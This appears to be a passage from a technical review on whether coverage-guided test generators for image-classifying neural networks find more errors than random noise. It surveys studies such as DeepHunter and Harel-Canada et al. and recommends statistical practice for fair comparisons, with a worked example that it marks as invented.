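One way to test this explanation is to keep the attack and vary how strongly it pursues coverage. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, did this with projected gradient descent and the Carlini–Wagner attack. The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for a small perturbation that causes an error, and they extended it to minimise

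attack loss + size of the perturbation + λ · Σ D(aₗ, U)

The attack loss is low when the network makes an error. In the last term, aₗ is the activations of layer l, U is a uniform distribution, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. The divergence is large when a few neurons account for most of a layer's activity. Reducing it pushes all neurons towards the average, so some inactive ones cross the threshold and count as covered.

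The weight λ sets how much coverage matters, and λ = 0 is the original attack. The table gives the average attack success rate at each weight:

| λ | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 65% |
| 1 | 53% |
| 10 | 51% |
| 100 | 48% |
| 1,000 | 43% |
| 10,000 | 38% |
| 100,000 | 35% |

This is an on-off comparison for a gradient attack, with the same attack as its baseline. It includes neither unguided mutation nor random noise.

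Pursuing coverage lowered the success rate, but this doesn't show that coverage leads the search away from errors. Any second objective competes with the first, so rewarding something irrelevant, such as the brightness of one corner of the image, might have lowered the success rate by a similar amount. A control with an irrelevant term would distinguish between the two explanations.

Noise would also help to interpret the 35% success rate at the other end of the table, where λ = 100,000 and the coverage term probably dominates. Random noise might have reached 35% too, so this rate may not be evidence for coverage. The budgets for projected gradient descent ranged from 0.1 to 0.3, and in *PRBench* uniform noise at 0.12 changed an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's answer on more than half of all draws. The success rate also includes images that the networks misclassify without any perturbation.

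Raising λ didn't always raise coverage. With an activation threshold of 0.2, the unmodified images covered 22.8% of neurons on average, and the modified attacks produced an average relative increase of 17%. For one steering network, however, average coverage fell at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.75.

Harel-Canada and colleagues therefore also compared coverage itself with the attack success rate, using 2,095 test sets of 100 images each. Only two of the 64 combinations of network, attack and activation threshold showed a strong positive correlation, and 33 showed a negative one. Both strong correlations, 0.76 and 0.75, came from the same MNIST network under the Carlini–Wagner attack. Under projected gradient descent, that network's correlations at the same thresholds were −0.16 and −0.10.

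They also checked whether coverage makes the network's outputs more varied. Each test set began with equal numbers of images from every class, and they measured how evenly the network spread its predictions across the classes after the attack. Coverage had a strong positive correlation with evenness in only 3 of the 64 combinations and a negative one in 21. Some classes activate more neurons than others, so raising coverage pushes predictions towards those classes.

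This result seems to conflict with Lee and colleagues' finding that coverage correlates with the number of different errors, but the two studies measured variety differently. Lee and colleagues counted the wrong classes found for each original image, while Harel-Canada and colleagues measured the balance of predictions across a whole test set. A search could find several wrong classes for every image and still favour the same few classes overall.

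Harel-Canada and colleagues say their results show a lack of correlation, and they warn against making neuron coverage the objective of test generation, but they don't call coverage useless.

### Coverage-guided mutation against gradient attacks

Yan and colleagues compared DeepHunter with projected gradient descent by generating 1,000 images with each method for each of eight networks.

| Networks | Errors, DeepHunter | Errors, gradient attack | Average largest pixel change, DeepHunter | Average largest pixel change, gradient attack |
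|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three for MNIST | 84.3–92.5% | 100% | 0.96–0.99 | 0.3 |
| VGG-16 for CIFAR-10 | 94.4% | 88.7% | 3.11 | 0.031 |
| ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10 | 94.4% | 99.8% | 3.24 | 0.031 |
| Three for SVHN | 61.7–92.4% | 99.9–100% | 0.68–0.71 | 0.031 |

The gradient attack found more errors on seven of the eight networks, with much smaller changes to the images. The sizes of the changes are only a rough guide, because rotating or shifting an image can turn a black pixel white without changing what the picture shows. The CIFAR-10 figures for DeepHunter also exceed 1, so they can't be on the usual pixel scale from 0 to 1.

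The baseline here is a gradient attack. It has no coverage feedback, but it also differs from DeepHunter in its mutations, the size of its changes and its use of gradients. The comparison shows that DeepHunter is weaker at finding errors near an image, but not whether it would do better or worse without its coverage feedback.

DeepHunter's error rates are also hard to interpret. In this comparison, the smallest MNIST network misclassified 92.5% of DeepHunter's images. In a later experiment in the same paper, the same network, before retraining, classified about 88% of coverage-guided images correctly. The two sets of images must differ, perhaps because the first consists mainly of mutants that DeepHunter had saved as errors. The share of errors among a tool's saved images is a poor measure of how often its mutations cause errors.

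Yan and colleagues ran two further experiments that tested the coverage signal more directly. In one, they added examples from projected gradient descent to a test set, ten at a time. Five of the six coverage measures rose quickly and then levelled off, while the attack went on producing adversarial examples. A generator guided by any of those five measures would have received almost no feedback after the early images.

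In the other, they changed the gradient attack to limit the change in coverage while it searched for errors. The attack still succeeded almost every time on all the networks. So at least a search that can follow gradients doesn't need new coverage to reach an error.

### Replication with more networks

*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) repeated this work and added a collection of satellite images, a larger network and the fast gradient sign method, a gradient attack that needs less computation. Gradient attacks again caused errors significantly more often than DeepHunter (p < 0.001). Neither study included a random-noise baseline.

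They also tested two versions of DeepHunter, one that could only change pixel values, for example by adjusting contrast or adding noise, and one that could only blur the image or move its pixels, for example by rotation. The two versions' error rates didn't differ significantly (p = 0.45), so geometric changes such as rotation don't appear to explain why DeepHunter found fewer errors than gradient attacks.

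Yan and colleagues had found that retraining on images from either method protected a network only against that method's kind of errors. After retraining on coverage-guided images, networks still had almost no accuracy under projected gradient descent. Training on projected gradient descent raised accuracy under that attack to between 9.6% and 50.6%, but it lowered the SVHN networks' accuracy on coverage-guided images by about five percentage points. Yan and colleagues attributed this to the different kinds of changes that the two methods make. Yang and colleagues also confirmed the finding but rejected this explanation.

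Yang and colleagues found that training on a gradient attack gave no better protection when DeepHunter was limited to changing pixel values, so rotation and blurring do not appear to be the reason. They conclude that coverage-guided and gradient-based methods uncover different defects even when both use the same kind of change.

That conclusion doesn't establish a benefit from coverage. A contrast change alters many pixels together and can be much larger than a gradient attack's budget, so training on small perturbations may not prepare a network for it. The same contrast changes might expose the same defects without coverage feedback, but only an unguided run of DeepHunter could show this.

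### Errors that add coverage and errors that don't

Yang and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes closer to isolating the coverage signal. They applied random changes to images from part of the training data and selected changed images that the network misclassified. One arm kept only the misclassified images that raised the coverage of the training set, and the other kept only those that didn't. In each arm, they added the selected images to the training data, retrained the network and repeated the process with the next part of the data.

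Both arms used the same kinds of mutation and contained only errors, so they differed mainly in whether the errors added coverage. If coverage identifies the more valuable errors, retraining on the errors that added coverage should produce better networks. Yang and colleagues compared the retrained networks on 11 measures of quality, such as how often they misclassified adversarial examples. None of the measures differed significantly (p-values from 0.079 to 0.487).

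These p-values don't rule out a small difference in usefulness between the two kinds of error. The experiment also measures how much errors help retraining, not how many errors a generator finds. Coverage could not guide the search, because it only sorted mutants that random changes had already produced.

Pavlitskaya and colleagues ran a similar test on a different task, finding people in pictures of crowds. They used YOLOv3, a network that draws a box around each person it detects. A mutated image counted as an error if the network's average precision, a measure of how well it finds the people, fell to at most 60% of its value on the original image (30% in a stricter version). In the runs with coverage, the mutated image also had to have higher coverage than the original.

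Some runs used natural mutations, such as changes in brightness and scale. The others used an attack called Daedalus, which makes a detector report many objects that aren't there. After each run, Pavlitskaya and colleagues retrained the network with the errors they had found. The table shows the average relative improvement over the original network on three kinds of test images:

| Mutations | Test images | With the coverage requirement | Without it |
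|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | Unmodified | 26.29% | 25.93% |
| Natural | Adversarial | 60.25% | 63.46% |
| Natural | Corrupted, for example by noise or blur | 36.71% | 39.34% |
| Daedalus attack | Unmodified | 26.35% | 27.16% |
| Daedalus attack | Adversarial | 63.50% | 67.19% |
| Daedalus attack | Corrupted, for example by noise or blur | 35.93% | 36.38% |

The networks did slightly better without the coverage requirement in five of the six rows. The differences are too small to show that coverage does harm, because each figure without coverage is an average over only two networks. For example, the two networks for natural mutations improved by 58.34% and 68.58% on adversarial images, a much larger gap than that between the columns.

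This study uses the most relevant baseline for this question, the same mutations without the coverage requirement. But the paper compares retrained networks and doesn't report how many errors were found with and without the requirement. For a fixed set of mutants, the requirement can only reduce the number of errors, because every error that raises coverage would also count without it. Coverage could increase the number only by guiding later mutations.

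Pavlitskaya and colleagues compared each mutant's coverage with that of its own original, while DeepHunter checks for activity that no earlier test has produced. A mutant could activate more neurons than its original and still produce only activity that earlier tests had already produced, so the study doesn't rule out that DeepHunter's kind of feedback helps.

### The case for other coverage measures

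Defenders of coverage can reply that these studies mostly tested crude measures. Surprise coverage, an alternative, compares a network's activations on a test input with those on its training data. One version uses training images of the predicted class to estimate how likely the input's activations in a chosen layer are, and counts the input as more surprising the less likely they are. The measure then divides the range of surprise values into sections and reports the share of sections that the tests reach.

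This version did better than any structural measure on the equal-size test sets of Chen and colleagues. It correlated at least moderately with the share of adversarial inputs for five of the nine networks. The correlation was about 0.91 for an MNIST network and at least 0.96 for the steering network whose neuron coverage had been lowered by changed lighting.

However, the result depends heavily on the upper limit set for surprise coverage, which lets a tester exclude inputs so unusual that they have nothing to do with the network's task. Chen and colleagues first set the limit at the highest value in their data, then lowered it to exclude the most surprising tenth of the inputs. This changed the correlations for a CIFAR-10 network from between 0.54 and 0.71 to between −0.83 and −0.86, and those for the MNIST network from about 0.91 to between −0.23 and 0.08. Testers had no established rule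 for choosing the limit.

Other researchers have continued to look beyond single neurons, with criteria such as neuron path coverage and a 2023 proposal by Yuan and colleagues that considers how the outputs of a whole layer are distributed. The failure of simple neuron coverage doesn't rule out a benefit from such criteria, and Yan and colleagues explicitly left open whether a different criterion might track robustness well.

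Coverage has uses other than finding errors. In their 2025 survey, Guo and colleagues distinguish generating new inputs from selecting existing ones and from judging whether a test set is adequate. Selection matters when a tester has many unlabelled images and can pay people to label only a few. The natural baseline is then a random selection of the same number of images, and a comparison with noise would be of little use.

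The survey still lists the relation between structural coverage and the goals of testing as an open challenge, along with the lack of standard evaluations. A high correlation between newer measures and adversarial inputs isn't enough to meet the first challenge, because it shows only that a measure can distinguish inputs that an attack has already changed. A test generator needs a signal that leads it from correctly classified inputs towards errors.

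## How should a comparison with random noise be run and reported?

A fair comparison uses the same starting inputs, perturbation budget and resources for the method and the noise, and compares their results input by input. It excludes inputs that the network already misclassifies, and it counts an error only if a person would still give the changed input its original label. Some of these choices can change whether the method or the noise performs better.

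### An invented comparison

The numbers in this example are invented. A research group has built a test generator that mutates images and wants to know whether the generator finds more errors than sign noise does. The group takes 1,000 test images and gives each method a budget of ε = 16/255 and 1,000 passes through the network per image. An image counts as broken if at least one of its changed versions causes an error.

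The network makes 100 clean errors, meaning it misclassifies 100 of the images before anyone changes them. Of the other 900 images, it misclassifies 180 after the generator changes them and 135 after noise is added.

| What the group counts | Generator | Sign noise |
|---|---|---|
| New errors among the 900 images | 20% | 15% |
| New errors and clean errors among all 1,000 | 28% | 23.5% |

Counting the clean errors inflates both rates, so even a method that changed nothing would have a success rate of 10%. It also makes the two arms look more alike, because the generator then appears to produce about a fifth more errors than noise instead of a third more.

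Carlini and colleagues note that some papers require the original input to be classified correctly, while others accept any change of class. Counting inputs that the network already misclassifies inflates the success rate, especially on harder tasks. *FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) tested a CIFAR-100 network with 74% accuracy and started only from the 7,400 test images that the network classified correctly. If it had used all 10,000 and counted every misclassification, each method would have started with a success rate of 26%.

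The group should still publish the network's clean accuracy of 90%. Readers can then work out its accuracy on all 1,000 images, which is 72% under the generator and 76.5% under noise.

### Pairing the results

Both arms used the same images, so the group can sort the 900 images by which arm broke them:

| | Noise breaks the image | Noise fails |
|---|---|---|
| Generator breaks the image | 110 | 70 |
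| Generator fails | 25 | 695 |

The generator did better on average, but it missed errors within the budget on the 25 images that only noise broke. At least 205 of the 900 images (22.8%) are therefore vulnerable, so the generator's 20% is an underestimate. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues recommend counting an input as broken if any attack succeeds on it, instead of reporting only the attack with the best average.

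The generator may have been unlucky on those 25 images. The group can rerun the generator on the same images with new random numbers. If it succeeds on most of them this time, bad luck is a good explanation. If it keeps failing, the group should check what the images have in common. For example, they might all be very dark, and the generator's mutations might have little effect on dark pixels.

The averages alone don't show how many images both methods broke. The generator would also have broken 180 images and noise 135 if both had succeeded on only 45 images, the generator alone on 135 and noise alone on 90. The generator would then have missed two thirds of the errors that noise found. Publishing one row of results per image lets readers build the table themselves.

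McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, checks whether a paired difference could be due to chance. It ignores the images on which both arms succeeded or both failed, because these don't favour either arm. If the arms were equally good, each of the other images would be equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. With b images broken only by the generator and c broken only by noise, the test statistic is

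(b − c)² / (b + c) = (70 − 25)² / 95 = 21.3

When the arms are equally good, this statistic exceeds 3.84 5% of the time, and the probability that it reaches 21.3 or more is less than 1 in 100,000. If b + c is small, say below 25, it is better to calculate the coin-toss probability exactly.

The group should also report the size of the difference, 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.9 to 7.1. The test assumes the images are independent, so the group can't count 50 mutants of one photograph as 50 separate results.

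### Success curves over the budget

Suppose that the group repeats the invented comparison at other budgets:

| ε | Generator | Sign noise |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 3% | 3% |
| 8/255 | 8% | 6% |
| 16/255 | 20% | 15% |
| 32/255 | 55% | 60% |
| 64/255 | 96% | 97% |

The generator does better than random noise at 16/255 and worse at 32/255, and the two hardly differ at 4/255 and 64/255. A paper that tested only one of these perturbation sizes would therefore reach a conclusion that depended on which size it chose.

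The ranking of real attacks can reverse in the same way. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Performance Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks*, compared the basic iterative method with a version that adds momentum, so that each step also follows the direction of earlier steps. On CIFAR-10, the momentum version had the higher success rate at smaller Euclidean distances, but the curves crossed near 100% success, after which the basic version did better. Most of the attack papers they surveyed had compared methods at one or a few points.

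They propose summarising each curve by the area under it over a stated range of budgets. In the invented example, this is equivalent to averaging the success rate over the range, with straight lines between the measured points. The generator averages 11.2% against 8.5% for noise from 4/255 to 16/255, but 52.5% against 53.6% from 4/255 to 64/255. Because the choice of range can reverse the result, as the choice of a single budget can, the group should choose the range before seeing the results and publish the whole curve.

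### Tuning both arms

Wu and colleagues found that an attack's settings, such as the step size or the number of steps, affect its measured performance, and that the best setting can depend on the budget. They assume that an attacker knows which setting works best, so they divide the range of budgets into intervals and use each attack's best result in each interval.

A comparison with random noise is fair only if every method gets the same amount of tuning. Suppose researchers try 20 settings of their generator but only one kind of noise, and the 20 settings are all equally good. If chance gives the measured success rates a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the best of the 20 will look, on average, about 1.9 points better than it is.

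Researchers can tune the noise too, by trying uniform noise, sign noise and several widths of Perlin noise, with as many trials as the generator gets. They should choose the settings for both methods on one set of images and compare the methods on another, so that a lucky result during tuning doesn't count in the comparison. Carlini and colleagues also ask researchers to report all settings and how they chose them.

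### Equal time or equal numbers of inputs?

A generator that measures coverage after every pass is slower than noise. Suppose that each pass takes the generator 4 milliseconds and noise 1 millisecond, and that the invented success rates at ε = 16/255 depend on the number of passes as follows:

| Passes per image | Generator | Sign noise |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 12% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 20% | 15% |
| 4,000 | 24% | 21% |

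The generator breaks more images than noise for the same number of passes. But after one second per image, the generator has made 250 passes and broken 12% of the images, while noise has made 1,000 and broken 15%. After four seconds, the generator has broken 20% and noise 21%. The comparison should use equal numbers of passes if a company charges for each query, and equal time if the group runs the network on its own computer. If people have to check every result by hand, the limit may be the number of inputs they can check.

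In *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, Böhme and Paul (2015) work out, for an idealised case, how much slower a systematic method can be before random testing is the better choice. They divide a program's inputs into k regions. All the inputs in a region either cause the same error or cause none. Random testing takes one unit of time to draw an input, and every input is equally likely. Systematic testing takes c units to pick a region that it hasn't tried yet.

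One goal is to reach a confidence x, which means that a share x of all inputs lies in regions that the tester has tried. The argument has three steps:

1. Systematic testing has to try xk regions on average, which takes cxk units of time.
2. Random testing misses a region containing a share q of the inputs in all of N draws with probability (1 − q)^N. On average, the region then adds q(1 − q)^N to the untried share, which is at most about 1/(eN) for any q, where e is 2.718. With k regions, the untried share is at most k/(eN).
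3. Random testing therefore reaches confidence x after at most about k/(e(1 − x)) draws. Systematic testing takes longer than this if

   c > 1 / (e · x · (1 − x))

For a confidence of 90%, the limit is 4.1, so if a random test takes 10 milliseconds, a systematic test has to take less than 41. The real limit is often lower. If there are k regions of equal size, random testing needs about 2.3k tests and systematic testing 0.9k, so systematic testing loses its advantage at about 26 milliseconds per test. Böhme and Paul also found in simulations that systematic testing may need to be much faster than their limit requires.

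The other goal is to find as many errors as possible in a fixed time. If there is time for N random draws, and one draw hits the smallest region of errors with probability p, random testing finds more errors on average when

c > N / (k · (1 − (1 − p)^N))

With 1,000 regions and 10,000 draws, the limit is about 16 when p is 1 in 10,000 and about 1,000 when p is 1 in a million. A slow method can therefore be worthwhile if errors are rare enough, as they usually are near an image.

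These limits favour coverage-guided generators because they assume an idealised method that never tries the same region twice and is given each region's boundaries. In practice, a section of a neuron's output range can contain both correctly classified and misclassified inputs.

Measuring coverage can slow a generator down far more than fourfold. Vekariya and colleagues ran a modified version of DeepHunter for 15,000 rounds with each of seven coverage measures. On CIFAR-100, this took 9,354 minutes (six and a half days) with k-multisection coverage and 126 minutes with latent space class dispersion, which measures how far an input's internal representation lies from the centre of its class. At these speeds, about 1.1 million rounds with the faster measure would take as long as 15,000 with k-multisection coverage.

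The slower coverage measures brought little benefit, because retraining on the errors found with each measure improved the networks about equally. But all the runs used some form of coverage, so the study doesn't show what an unguided run would have found in the same time.

Measuring coverage can also take longer on larger networks. Neuron coverage took 184 minutes on a small MNIST network and 2,406 minutes on the CIFAR-100 network. *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing*, the 2014 version of Böhme and Paul's analysis, concludes more generally that if a testing method's analysis time grows with program size, random testing is more efficient for programs above a certain size.

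Böhme and Paul propose that testers use both methods, starting with random testing and switching to systematic testing once it is likely to find more errors per unit of time. In their simulations, this combination did at least about as well as the better method alone.

### Repeating the runs

McNemar's test accounts for chance variation between images, but not between runs. A generator that fools the network on 180 images in one run might fool it on 171 in another run with different random numbers.

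Researchers in software testing have long neglected to account for chance when evaluating randomised methods. *A practical guide for using statistical tests to assess randomized algorithms* (Arcuri and Briand, 2011) reviewed papers from 2009 and found that most of those with randomised methods didn't do this properly. The later journal version, *A Hitchhiker's guide to statistical tests for assessing randomized algorithms*, added papers from 2010 and reached the same conclusion.

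*Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees et al., 2018) found similar problems in studies of fuzzing, which tests programs with large numbers of automatically generated inputs. Most of these studies reported only one run. The paper recommended several runs and a statistical test against a baseline under the same conditions. *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!* (2021) summarises this advice as 30 runs of 24 hours each, the Mann–Whitney U test, and the Â₁₂ measure of effect size. None of the studies it lists had used 30 runs.

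Â₁₂ is the chance that a random run of one method finds more errors than a random run of the other, with ties counting as half. Suppose that the group runs both arms five times with four seconds per image, and they break these numbers of images:

- Generator: 171, 176, 180, 184 and 189
- Noise: 182, 186, 188, 192 and 197

The generator wins 4 of the 25 possible pairings of a generator run with a noise run, so Â₁₂ is 0.16. A value of 0.5 would mean that neither arm tends to win. The effect looks large, but the Mann–Whitney p-value is 0.095, so five runs of each arm aren't enough to rule out chance at the usual 5% level. If Â₁₂ were still 0.16 after 30 runs of each arm, the p-value would be below 1 in 100,000.

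No single statistic is enough to summarize the comparison. *UNIFUZZ* (2020), a platform for comparing fuzzers, recommends reporting several together, such as the mean, median and p-value. Repeating the runs on one network doesn't show whether the result would hold for another, even one with the same design and training data.

### Choosing the starting inputs

The starting inputs, which fuzzing researchers call seeds, can affect the results as much as the method does. Klees and colleagues warn that two sets of seeds may give quite different results, and recommend documenting the choice and trying several sets, including an empty input. An image classifier has no real equivalent of an empty input, since a blank image has no correct label. The closest substitute is a random selection of correctly classified images, with the same images used for the method and the random-noise baseline.

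A generator may also leave most of its seed images unused. Vekariya and colleagues compared three rules for choosing which image to mutate next, and measured the share of seeds that produced at least one error. The share averaged 7% with TensorFuzz's rule, 65% with DeepHunter's and 78% with a new rule that limits how often the generator can mutate versions of the same seed.

The rule mattered more than the coverage measure when they retrained their CIFAR-100 network on the errors. Accuracy on new mutated images rose by 84 percentage points with the new rule, 77 with DeepHunter's and 24 with TensorFuzz's. So one tool could beat another by spreading its effort more evenly, and researchers might wrongly credit its coverage measure.

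This also affects the paired table, because an image that a generator never mutates still counts as a failure for that generator. Either both arms should use the same number of passes on every image, or the group should report how many images it tried in each arm.

### What counts as a finding?

A misclassified image is evidence against the network only if the network's answer is really wrong. A mutation can turn a digit into a meaningless smudge, or turn a 5 into a readable 6, in which case "6" is the right answer.

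Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, checked how often this happens. They collected images from five test generators on MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and ImageNet, all of which had caused an error according to their original labels. They had 220 people identify what the images showed, two per image. They counted an image as valid if both people could assign it to one of the classes, and discarded it if only one could.

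The results for SVHN were the worst. The last column multiplies the two before it, which gives a rough share of images that reveal a real error:

| Generator | Valid images | Valid images that kept their label | Real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 77% | 79% | 61% |
| DLFuzz | 96% | 50% | 48% |
| Feature Perturbations | 81% | 46% | 37% |
| Sinvad | 90% | 9% | 8% |
| DeepJanus | 61% | 9% | 5% |

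Sinvad and Feature Perturbations alter the internal values of an image-generating network, and DeepJanus edits a line drawing of the digit. Most of Sinvad's images looked like house numbers, but they usually no longer looked like the original digit.

Software can check validity too, but it may be biased against noisy images. Across all three collections, two automated checkers classified 84% of the images as valid and matched human judgments about 78% of the time. Both learn what the training images look like. On MNIST, one of them rejected 59 of 99 images from DLFuzz that both people had accepted. MNIST digits have a plain black background, so even faint noise makes an image differ noticeably from the training images. Filtering the results with this checker could wrongly remove many errors found using random noise.

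People should therefore check the results of both arms without knowing which arm produced each image. In the invented comparison, suppose that they check one misclassified image for each success and find that 36 of the generator's 180 have lost their label, compared with 3 of the 135 from noise. Of the 36 photographs on which the generator loses its success, noise also broke 22, and these now count for noise alone. The other 14 move to the images that neither arm broke, as do the 3 that noise loses, which only noise had broken. The table becomes:

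| | Noise finds a real error | Noise fails |
|---|---|---|
| Generator finds a real error | 88 | 56 |
| Generator fails | 44 | 712 |

The generator's lead falls from 45 images to 12. McNemar's statistic falls from 21.3 to 1.44 (p = 0.23), so the remaining lead could easily be due to chance.

Counting near-identical errors separately can also inflate a result. Vekariya and colleagues collected 923,289 errors on CIFAR-100 from at most 7,400 starting images, an average of about 125 or more per image. Many of these may have the same cause. Counting each starting image once, as in the invented comparison, prevents a few fragile images from dominating the total.

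It still doesn't show how many distinct faults a network has. In ordinary software, several crashes belong to one bug if a single repair stops them all, and Klees and colleagues recommend counting bugs this way. They criticise studies that counted "unique crashes", for example by treating crashes with different code coverage as different. *SoK* (2024), a review of how researchers evaluate fuzzers, repeats the advice to measure bugs and not to rely on coverage alone. In a comparison with random noise, using coverage to tell errors apart would also favour a coverage-guided generator, because such a generator keeps inputs that add coverage.

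A neural network has no single line of code to repair, and researchers have no agreed list of fault types. Vekariya and colleagues leave sorting errors into faults to future work. For now, a group running the comparison can report the number of images with at least one error and, as Lee and colleagues did, the number of different wrong classes for each starting image.
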